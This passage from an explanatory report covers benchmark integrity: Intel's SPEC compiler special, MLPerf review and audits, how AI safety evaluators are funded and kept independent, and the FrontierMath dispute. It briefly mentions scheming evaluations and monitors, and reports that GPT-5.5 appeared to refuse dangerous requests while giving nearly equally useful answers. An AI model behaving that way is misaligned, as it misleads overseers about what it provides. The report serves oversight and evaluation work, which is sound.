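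ServeTheHome first reported "well over 2000" affected results, then, after looking further, more than 2,500 in a second article. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600, the figure other outlets used. According to ServeTheHome, most of the results seemed to involve Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. Many of the sponsors were server makers such as Dell and HPE, which had used Intel's compiler and may not have known about the optimisation.

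The penalty was milder than headlines such as TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* suggested. When a published result breaks the rules, SPEC usually replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and states the reason. Here it left the scores visible "for historical reference" and said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. But the warning remains on each affected result's page, whereas the TPC eventually drops withdrawn results from its public list.

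The warning came too late for most buyers, including customers who compared servers during 2023. According to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, the finding came from an internal audit at SPEC. ServeTheHome noticed that Intel had already dropped the optimisation from the compiler that vendors were using for its next generation of processors, and suspected that SPEC had discovered the problem some time earlier.

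So many reviews could easily have missed the optimisation because it was inside the compiler, and the sponsors disclosed the compiler's version and settings. Nettrix used one set of options for all the C++ programs in its base run, as the rules require. The distinction between base and peak gave no protection, because the compiler gave xalancbmk special treatment without any special setting. Nettrix reused its base run of this test as its peak run. Reviewing 2,600 results also gave SPEC far fewer than 2,600 independent chances to find the problem, since reviewers kept seeing much the same disclosure.

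A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's first article suggested that developers may gradually tune a compiler to the test programs without meaning to, because they run every new version on the same set. That could well explain many small gains, but it less easily explains a gain of 50% or more on one program, or SPEC's finding that the compiler relied on knowledge of the test data.

### A stricter definition of cheating

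The 2026 rules explicitly ban benchmark specials. Under these rules, a compiler optimisation counts as a special if it detects SPEC's programs by name, contains parts of their code, or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC test before compilation. The third criterion closely matches SPEC's description of what Intel's compiler did.

A vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up an independently written program that people use. The median of ten runs with the optimisation must be more than 1.75% faster than the median of ten runs without it. If the optimisation cuts the median time from 100 seconds to 98, the program runs about 2.0% faster and the defence succeeds. A cut to 98.5 seconds is a gain of only 1.5%, which leaves open whether the optimisation is a special.

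If an optimisation passes both tests or neither, the committee has to use its judgment and consider, for example, whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation would ever occur in ordinary software. The vendor must let SPEC review the source code and input data of any program it uses as evidence. This partly solves the problem in the Intel case, where reviewers had the settings but could not see how the compiler worked.

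SPEC also changed the tests. Xalancbmk isn't in the 2026 suites, and SPEC planned to stop accepting results from the 2017 suites six months after the new ones appeared. Compiler writers had been able to study the old programs for almost nine years.

### From submission to publication at MLPerf

MLCommons runs MLPerf mainly to test hardware and the software that drives it. The MLPerf Training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train an AI model to a set level of quality, and the Inference benchmarks measure how quickly it can run a trained model. A buyer can learn from a high score that the computer is fast, but can learn little about the quality of the model. MLCommons also has a safety benchmark for AI models, called AILuminate.

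Sponsors enter one of two main divisions. In the closed division, they must use a model equivalent to the one MLCommons provides, so that differences in speed come from the system. In the open division, they can change the model or the method. A third division, for inference over a network, has much the same disclosure rules as the closed one. MLCommons also sorts results by whether customers can get the product.

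| Category | Conditions in the 2024 version of the rules |
|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy or rent the system, and at least one outsider has already done so |
| Preview | The sponsor must resubmit the system as Available, usually by the next round, and match its earlier performance, or MLCommons marks the first result invalid |
| Research, development or internal | The system meets neither set of conditions, and the sponsor has to wait at least 221 days before entering its unreleased components as Available |

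The categories stop a vendor from passing off a laboratory prototype as a product. Sponsors of Available systems must provide the source code or identify software that others can obtain, while sponsors of preview or research systems can keep some of the software private.

Unlike SPEC, which accepts results all year, MLCommons collects them in rounds, and everyone in a round has the same deadline.

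| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 8 weeks before the deadline | Sponsors register and begin attending meetings |
| Deadline, a Friday | Sponsors hand in code, logs and results, and half an hour later they receive a summary of everyone's scores |
| Week 1 | Sponsors inspect each other's code and file objections |
| Week 2 | Sponsors respond, and the review committee decides |
| Week 3 | Sponsors correct their code, and can withdraw results until Wednesday |
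| Week 4 | MLCommons publishes all the results and code at once |

Every sponsor must review at least one other submission. MLCommons ranks the sponsors by how many results they submitted and pairs neighbours in the ranking, which gives a company with hundreds of results a reviewer with a similar workload. An objection must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break, and name both the company objecting and the company it objects to.

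The review committee includes a representative of each sponsor and officials of MLCommons. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the sponsors vote, with one vote per company, and can vote on their own submissions. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", since competitors are on the committee too. Officials who have not submitted anything can break a tie, and if none of them is able and willing to, a random number generator breaks it.

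If the committee upholds an objection, the sponsor has to fix its code. A sponsor that can't produce an acceptable fix may have to move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee can leave a mistake uncorrected until the next round if all such mistakes together change performance by less than 2% and don't affect the ranking. The sponsors can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to depart from the rules or exclude a submission they consider deceptive.

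The review may correct errors, but it doesn't stop sponsors from choosing what to publish. Sponsors have known each other's scores for 19 days by their last chance to withdraw, so a company that was slower than a rival can drop that result and publish the ones in which it did well. Under the TPC's rules, withdrawing a published result does not end the review. At MLPerf, a sponsor can withdraw results before the public has seen any.

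Outsiders also cannot find out how often objections succeed. The committee's discussions, votes and decisions are confidential, apart from their general nature. MLCommons deletes the private collection of submissions after the next round, and earlier decisions do not count as precedents. The Intel case therefore provides much better evidence about review by rivals than any MLPerf objection that sponsors settle before publication. For example, AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* reports that some of the company's September 2025 results in the open division met all the closed division's requirements. Readers can study the published code but cannot see what the reviewers thought of it.

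MLCommons has a separate procedure that lets any member complain about published results. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who normally writes a report about a page long. The procedure covers violations whose correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. By Phoronix's figures, an error the size of Intel's would have exceeded that threshold in one of SPEC's suites but not in the other.

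### What an MLPerf auditor looks for

Rivals reading code can miss things that only show up on the machine, so MLCommons also audits some inference results. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes an inspection that takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and usually connects to the machine remotely. Only systems in the Available category are eligible, and the auditor asks for evidence that a customer has received one.

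The auditor first checks that the hardware and software match the sponsor's description, then chooses which tests to repeat, at random if desired, and compares the new scores with the submitted ones. By convention, a difference of more than 2% is significant. A sponsor that doesn't know which tests the auditor will choose has to be ready to reproduce all of them.

Two further checks target benchmark specials. A system could appear very fast by returning stored answers from earlier runs. To rule this out, the auditor can ask the sponsor to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers will then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the software speeds up models outside the benchmark, or the same model with layers of a different size. A similar check on other XML software might have exposed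 Intel's compiler much sooner.

### Advertising an MLPerf score

Anyone can run an MLPerf benchmark, but only members and approved test partners can submit results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require everyone else to put the word "unverified" next to each score and add a footnote stating that MLCommons did not verify it. Companies whose results went through review can call them "verified" or "official".

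A company that compares two MLPerf scores has to point out any difference in division, availability, verification or number of chips. It couldn't, for example, advertise that its prototype beat a rival's much smaller finished product and mention only the scores. It also can't compare an MLPerf score with the result of another test. Participants have to keep their results secret until the official publication date, and non-participants must wait another two weeks, so the reviewed results reach the press first.

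Any outsider can report a violation. The company then has three working days from MLCommons' notice to take the material down. MLCommons can also demand a public correction, issue its own statement, ban the company from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. Missing a round would probably hurt a company that wants to sell AI hardware more than the TPC's fines of a few thousand dollars.

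### When rivals are good reviewers

Rivals will put time into a review only if they expect to gain from it. If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 19% with two competitors, 41% with five and 88% with 20. Independence matters as well as numbers, because 20 companies that use the same faulty compiler could all overlook the same fault.

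MLPerf has many participants. In September 2025, 24 companies submitted results for its most popular inference test, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Digital Applied (2026) counted 24 organisations, four of them first-time participants, and 95 systems in the June 2026 training round.

Not all of these companies are rivals. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD and nine partners that used its chips, including Dell, Cisco and Oracle, submitted results in the inference round of April 2026. The partners' scores came within 4% of AMD's own, which is reassuring because it means other companies could get similar speeds from AMD's chips. But a partner has little reason to expose a mistake that also makes its own servers look faster.

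Partnerships also affect the voting. MLCommons allows one vote for a company and all its subsidiaries, but each partner has its own vote. In a round with 24 sponsors, a chip maker with nine partners would have ten of the 13 votes needed for a majority if they all sided with it, while a start-up without partners would have one. The large server makers sell machines with chips from several companies, so they are unlikely to vote as a bloc. They also have less to gain from a strict ruling against any of their suppliers.

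Even strong competitors need the right material to check a result. In MLPerf, they can compare two results because both systems did the same task, and they can object to a particular line of code because they have the code. SPEC's reviewers had a common test but could not see inside Intel's compiler. AI developers compete just as fiercely, but they normally don't share an unreleased model's weights or training details with each other, and outsiders often struggle to reproduce even published scores.

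Finally, the correction has to come before customers move on to newer products. In parts of the September 2025 round, the best systems were up to 50% faster than the best of six months earlier, so a company gains very little by exposing an error a year late. MLCommons' fixed calendar helps by concentrating the scrutiny in the three weeks before anyone can advertise a score.

Rival review also does nothing about companies that never submit. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page says over 100 organisations are building chips for inference. That is several times the number that take part, and many participants build servers around someone else's chips. In April 2026, Intel was the only maker of server processors to submit a result that used no accelerator chips. Buyers can't tell whether a company stayed away because its product is slow or because it is small and couldn't spare engineers for months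 of tuning and meetings.

### Who writes the tests

An obvious criticism of both consortia is that the companies competing on the tests also write them. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks employees of NVIDIA and Krai for leading the work on a new text-to-video test, and employees of Dell and AMD for another new test. A company that leads this work can benefit without rigging anything, because it learns what the test will involve before its competitors do and may prefer a model that already runs well on its own products.

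MLCommons' rules partly address this problem. A task force's proposal normally goes to an advisory board, which can reject it or ask for changes, and the working groups are supposed to seek opinions from people who do not submit results. The working group, which includes competitors, then has to accept the test. For inference, MLCommons settles on the model about 14 weeks before the deadline, so every participant has at least that long to prepare, but the company that proposed the model still has a head start.

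SPEC depends more on existing software. It considered more than 70 programs for the 2026 suites and chose 38, many from open-source projects that anyone can inspect. AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA all have seats on the committee, so a vendor would find it hard to add a program that suited only its own processor.

Rivals are less likely to object to a test that suits all of them. Every company that SPEC lists on the CPU committee sells processors, servers or other computing products. The new suites allow up to 64 gigabytes of memory, where the old ones allowed 16, and more of the single-task integer tests can now use many processor cores. These changes may simply reflect how software has developed. They also favour large new machines over the ones customers already own, and no company on the committee would lose sales as a result.

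## Full fee, costs only or no fee: how AI safety evaluators are paid

AI developers don't normally review each other's unreleased models, so outside safety testing falls largely to specialist organisations. Among the best known, Apollo Research charges a market price, SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, and METR takes no money from AI companies. None of the three accepts a fee that depends on what it finds.

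### Apollo Research: a market price

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants evaluation to develop like larger, older industries, where people expect to pay for an inspection. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value, at least until the field reaches a point where "other mechanisms may be promising".

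Charging a full fee can make an evaluator more independent, because it allows the evaluator to save. If an organisation spends $4 million a year and earns 10% more than it spends, after three years it will have saved $1.2 million, enough to run for more than three months without a client. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has no savings from fees to use when a client leaves.

But nobody can confidently state the market price of an evaluation when there are only a few buyers and sellers. A developer could pay twice what a test is worth, and the excess would work like a gift to the evaluator. Apollo's published norms don't commit it to disclosing its fees, so readers couldn't spot an overpayment.

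Apollo Research refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation whose models it tests or expects to test. Without that rule, a company could pay an ordinary fee for an evaluation and then give Apollo a much larger research grant.

Evaluators can still receive AI companies' money indirectly. AI companies and charitable donors finance the AI Safety Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio and Apollo, the latter for work on monitors that detect scheming. Apollo's rule covers grants from the organisations it evaluates and doesn't mention pooled funds. A pooled grant is less worrying than a direct one because no single company can easily use it as a reward, but some of the money still comes from the industry.

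### SecureBio: costs for some tests

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone create a biological weapon. For some assessments it asks the AI company to cover the costs, and for others it takes no payment. Each public report discloses whether the company paid. SecureBio doesn't explain how it decides which companies to charge.

Charging only for costs removes the profit from an evaluation but only some of the evaluator's dependence on the client, because most of the cost is usually staff. For example, a hypothetical test might need $140,000 of staff time and $60,000 of outside services, and have a market price of $240,000. If the client goes elsewhere, the evaluator saves the $60,000 but still has to pay its staff, so it is $140,000 worse off if it charges only for costs, compared with $180,000 if it charges the market price.

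| Arrangement | Income lost | Costs saved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $240,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Costs only | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| No fee | $0 | $60,000 | None |

An evaluator that charges only its costs loses more than three-quarters as much as one that charges the full fee. It can avoid the shortfall only if it has other work for the same staff, or donors who will pay them.

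A company that pays SecureBio also gets less than OpenAI did when it commissioned questions for FrontierMath and received the solutions to most of them. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests and some entire tasks, and reports only summary scores, so that a developer can't work out which tasks to train on.

The larger conflict of interest comes from funding outside the evaluation contract. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's second division, which builds an early warning system for disease outbreaks. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board. If an evaluation costs $200,000, the grant equals the fees for 86 evaluations.

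SecureBio's two divisions have separate leadership and budgets, and the grant gives OpenAI no formal say over what the evaluators publish. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, the evaluators published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had covered the costs of that assessment too. On several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave a closely related answer that was nearly as useful. A single critical report can't rule out a gradual drift toward kinder wording, which would be hard to notice, even for the people writing the reports.

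### METR: donations and free tokens

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. Apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, it is funded by donations, and its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it considers independent funding crucial to choosing its own research and keeping that research accurate.

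METR used to accept donations from AI companies' employees, within limits, but now refuses any donation made or directed by a frontier company's employee. Such employees often own shares in their company. SecureBio, by contrast, has received funding from Anthropic employees while testing Anthropic's models.

METR does accept free use of the models. Companies normally charge for this by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. METR describes its free tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If 25 researchers each used $200 worth of tokens on 240 working days, the tokens would cost $1.2 million a year. Support on that scale makes METR's evaluations paid in the broad sense.

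Free tokens for testing a company's own model only make the test possible, as when a car maker lends a magazine a car to review. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a subsidy, as if the car maker also supplied fuel for the magazine's other journeys. Donations could replace the second kind, since METR could buy the same tokens as any other customer. METR doesn't publish a total for either.

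Relying on donations has drawbacks too. METR competes for staff with AI companies that can pay far more, so its fundraising limits how many researchers it can employ. Evaluators can also be criticized for their association with donors' views. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

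In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar criticism and traces how people move between evaluators, their funders and AI companies. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims" and so has little sympathy with the donors' priorities, but the criticism doesn't depend on that view. A donor who worries about catastrophe may prefer alarming results, or may pay for tests of catastrophic risks but not of everyday harms.

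Some donors also have money in the industry. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Such a donor's financial interest and worries about AI would tend to conflict, and a reader can't tell which is stronger. METR's long list of donors provides some protection, because no company it evaluates can cut off its funding and most of the donors could stop giving without forcing it to close.

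### Access that a company can withdraw

All three evaluators need access to models before release and to information inside the company, neither of which they can buy on the open market. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe a model too hard risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently, as well as smaller decisions. METR had taken no fee from any of the participants, so the pressure to stay on good terms with them must have had another source.

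That dependence has probably grown. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement by METR, describes informal trials for which companies supplied computing credits and some non-public access but made no formal commitment to continue. By October 2026, Anthropic was giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Because this access lets METR find out much more than an outsider could, METR would now lose much more if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

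Fees add to this pressure. An angry client can cut off both Apollo's income and its access, whereas METR, if it lost access, would keep its staff and could go on testing the public version of the model. On this comparison, METR's arrangement is the most independent of the three, provided its donations last. It may also be the hardest to copy, because donors would have to support every new evaluator as generously. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable" and argues that small organisations are especially vulnerable to depending on the companies they assess.

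One way to reduce the pressure is to make access mandatory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Access is less of a favour when a company has to give it to someone, but the company may still be able to choose an evaluator it likes.

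### Shares, former employees and gifts

Most evaluators also have rules for individual staff with conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company under test. Apollo Research removes staff from the evaluation of any company in which they have a financial interest. METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, and SecureBio also discloses conflicts relevant to an assessment. Both statements summarize longer policies. Anthropic goes further in one respect, saying evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

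Taking a shareholder off an evaluation works well if they are a junior engineer, but badly if they run the organisation, because everyone left on the evaluation reports to someone who would gain from a favourable result. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but staff in private companies can often sell only at certain times.

Former employees are harder to deal with. They may still own shares, have friends at the company or hope to go back, and Apollo's published norms have no rule for them beyond the one on financial interests. They also know where to look for problems. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of AI companies, so a permanent ban would leave few people to do the work. A ban of a year or two after leaving would exclude far fewer of them, but it would not remove what Kalkar and colleagues, quoting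 other researchers, call "cultural or social entanglement", in which evaluators and developers share friends and ways of thinking.

The rules on gifts differ mainly in which gifts they cover. Apollo refuses side grants from companies it tests, while METR refuses all company money and employees' donations but accepts tokens. SecureBio accepted a grant for another division from a foundation that partly owns a company it tests. Even Apollo's wording might allow such a grant, because a company's foundation is formally a separate organisation. A stricter rule would treat a company, its main shareholders and their foundations as one donor.

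### AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to agree on common rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, founded and chairs it. The Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as "a standard and checklist", sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Version 1 is dated December 4, 2025, eight days after Apollo published its norms.

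SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, explains how it meets the standard under five headings.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one users will get, asks for another without safety filters or safety training, and says so if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuses fees that depend on results, lets no developer control its research, and discloses funding and other conflicts |
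| Control of the analysis | Chooses the methods, and controls the interpretation and writing of its public reports |
| Transparency | Reports the tests, tools, settings, results, model versions and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Removes dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this affects the conclusions |

Another evaluator might meet the same standard in a different way. SecureBio, for example, can only ask developers for access. AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators, so a developer that refuses to supply a model without safeguards hasn't broken any promise of its own. The evaluator can respond only by telling readers what access it lacked.

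Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove an unfavourable result. A score can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, though, so the evaluator has to be willing to argue about it with a company whose help it will need again.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for loopholes in AEF-1 and illustrated them with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the ones he gave up.

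According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and the standard treats family, friends and colleagues too leniently. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps look fairly easy to close. The Forum could require evaluators to report job offers, set a minimum waiting period after they leave a developer and ask large donors to declare their holdings.

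Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. At SPEC and MLPerf, several rivals sit on each committee and can check one another. An evaluator controlled by one rival would have a reason to exaggerate every fault, and no other rivals would be there to check it.

Bak-Coleman's remaining point is that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a present evaluation. This is more serious because disclosure does so little about it. Every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so admitting it wouldn't help readers tell one evaluator from another. A better remedy would have to be written into the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests agreeing in advance on terms for revoking access, and rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar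 with a company. An evaluator whose turn will end on a fixed date has less to gain from pleasing the company, although there are not yet many organisations to rotate.

### Who checks the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum tightened its demands in September 2026, after several AI companies offered to place evaluators inside their offices. The more than 100 signatories of its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern and with which they have no "other significant commercial business". On the same day, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, which would appear to fail the second condition because it uses Claude Code heavily.

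The letter couldn't prevent the deal, because the Forum has no power over companies or over evaluators that don't belong to it. Its power over its own members also looks limited. METR helped write AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers*, and a SecureBio researcher co-wrote it, so evaluators wrote rules for themselves, much as hardware vendors did at the TPC. But the TPC requires an auditor or a review board to approve each result, and lets any member challenge it. SecureBio's own account of how it follows AEF-1 doesn't mention an outside check.

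Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator can't credibly certify its own staff, methods or status, and say the bodies that might do so are still emerging. Governments have begun to take on this role. Under a California law enacted in September 2026, organisations can apply to be officially designated as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, although developers don't have to hire them. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence.

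The European Union's AI Office is working on the same question. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. The AI Office's answer could matter more than any voluntary standard if developers have to follow it when they choose an evaluator. A rule against all developer fees would exclude Apollo's way of working and part of SecureBio's, and it would also apply to METR if free tokens counted as fees.

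## Is it enough to disclose the sponsor?

SecureBio and METR disclose the conflicts of interest that they don't avoid, and AEF-1 calls for other evaluators to do the same. Disclosure takes almost no effort, allows evaluators to keep their funding and lets readers decide how far to trust the results. But readers need to know how much to correct for the sponsor's influence, and they can seldom work that out from its name, as the dispute over FrontierMath shows.

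### The FrontierMath footnote

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and existing AI models could solve no more than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper on the benchmark, thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

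The footnote left out that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions. This came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the post, most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November release but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many never heard this. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

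OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept its word, it could have used them to choose between versions of a model, which can raise a score without training on the answers. Its competitors could not do this, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. The 50-problem holdout set was unfinished when the dispute began. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it tested the model on that set. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems in training o3.

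Epoch AI has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. Disclosure is useful to contributors even if nobody can estimate the bias, because a mathematician who doesn't want to help OpenAI can decline.

### Why o3 later scored 10%

On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of o3, which was by then generally available. The model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The two tests differed in several ways, so the 15-point gap between this score and OpenAI's does not alone show that OpenAI inflated its result.

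| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Public version, tuned for chat and use in products |
| Computing power | Possibly more for each problem | Public version, which used less than the one ARC Prize had tested |
| Supporting software | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Possibly the 180 in the November 2024 version | 290 in the February 2025 version |

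Epoch AI itself suggested that differences in computing, software and problems might explain why its score for o3 was lower than the one OpenAI promoted. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public version was a different model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, although the company promoted the higher one.

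The new problems probably don't explain the whole gap. If OpenAI used the 180 earlier problems, o3 solved about 45 of them. Even if the larger set contained all 180 and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. The change of problems would then account for fewer than ten of the 15 points, and the rest would have to come from differences in the model, the software or the computing power.

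Neither score shows whether OpenAI benefited from seeing the problems. A proper check would run one model, with the same settings, on both the holdout problems and equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It could detect only a large advantage, because with 50 problems in one group and 250 in the other, a model equally good at both would still show a gap of 13 points or more about one time in 20.

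Epoch AI found a similar discrepancy for a smaller model, o3-mini, and commented, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*). In December, knowing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath would have given a reader reason for caution, but no way to predict that the public version of o3 would score 10%. Details of the model and the computing power used would have helped more.

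### Experiments with coins and houses

Laboratory experiments have tested how people correct for a conflict of interest when they know exactly what it is. The best known are in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes them in detail.

In the first experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. The estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, others when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators were told about this conflict of interest in a note in large type under the advice.

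The second experiment had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers, but not estimators, saw the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator had the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write any disclosure by hand.

| Average | Coins, conflict hidden | Coins, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
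| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made the advice worse in both experiments. In the house experiment, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $26,000, compared with $11,000 for those who weren't told about it, but the advice they received was about $64,000 too high. They earned over a third less than the uninformed estimators. In the coin experiment, the fall in earnings just missed statistical significance. High and low guesses cancelled out after disclosure, so the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses missed by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 without disclosure.

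Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure possibly because they expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate, or because they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports follow-up studies that support both explanations. Support for the first was only partial, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosure because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence on guilt was stronger, as participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

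### How far the experiments apply

Sah, a co-author of that paper, later repeated the house experiment with small changes. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves readers worse off. The replication still doesn't support disclosure, because the warning didn't make estimates more accurate.

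*Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) changed the rules to resemble financial advice more closely. Investors could refuse to invest, which left the adviser with no extra earnings, and some could also pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. Disclosure alone did not make these advisers more biased. When investors both knew about the conflict and could punish the adviser, the bias fell sharply and investors' estimates improved.

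Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that punishment in Church and Kuang's experiment was certain once an investor chose it. Real advisers can usually defend a biased judgment as an honest one, and often believe that it is. Evaluators are in a similar position when they choose between two reasonable settings. A benchmark that competitors can rerun is closer to Church and Kuang's experiment, because an evaluator that reports a false score may lose its reputation, while a private test is closer to the coin-jar experiment.

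None of these advisers had a professional reputation to protect, and an evaluator's pay seldom rises with every point that readers add to their estimate. The experiments therefore don't justify predicting that AI evaluators will exaggerate more because they disclose a sponsor. They are better evidence that even a clear, specific warning may not help people find the right answer.

### Why readers don't know how much to discount

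Doctors and scientists often see disclosures but don't respond to them consistently. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found that physicians were less willing to believe industry-funded trials "independent of the trial's quality", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). But Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues found in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) that Dutch psychiatrists considered trials about as credible whether or not industry had funded them. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reported that readers of economics papers lost 30% of their trust on average when they saw a conflict of interest.

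*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test, which involved 838 people reviewing 1,480 actual manuscripts for a medical journal. The researchers showed some reviewers the authors' disclosures and withheld them from others. For papers with a declared conflict, reviewers who saw the disclosure gave an average rating of 2.96 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.85, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewers said conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them. When asked what score they would have given in the other group, they chose almost the same one.

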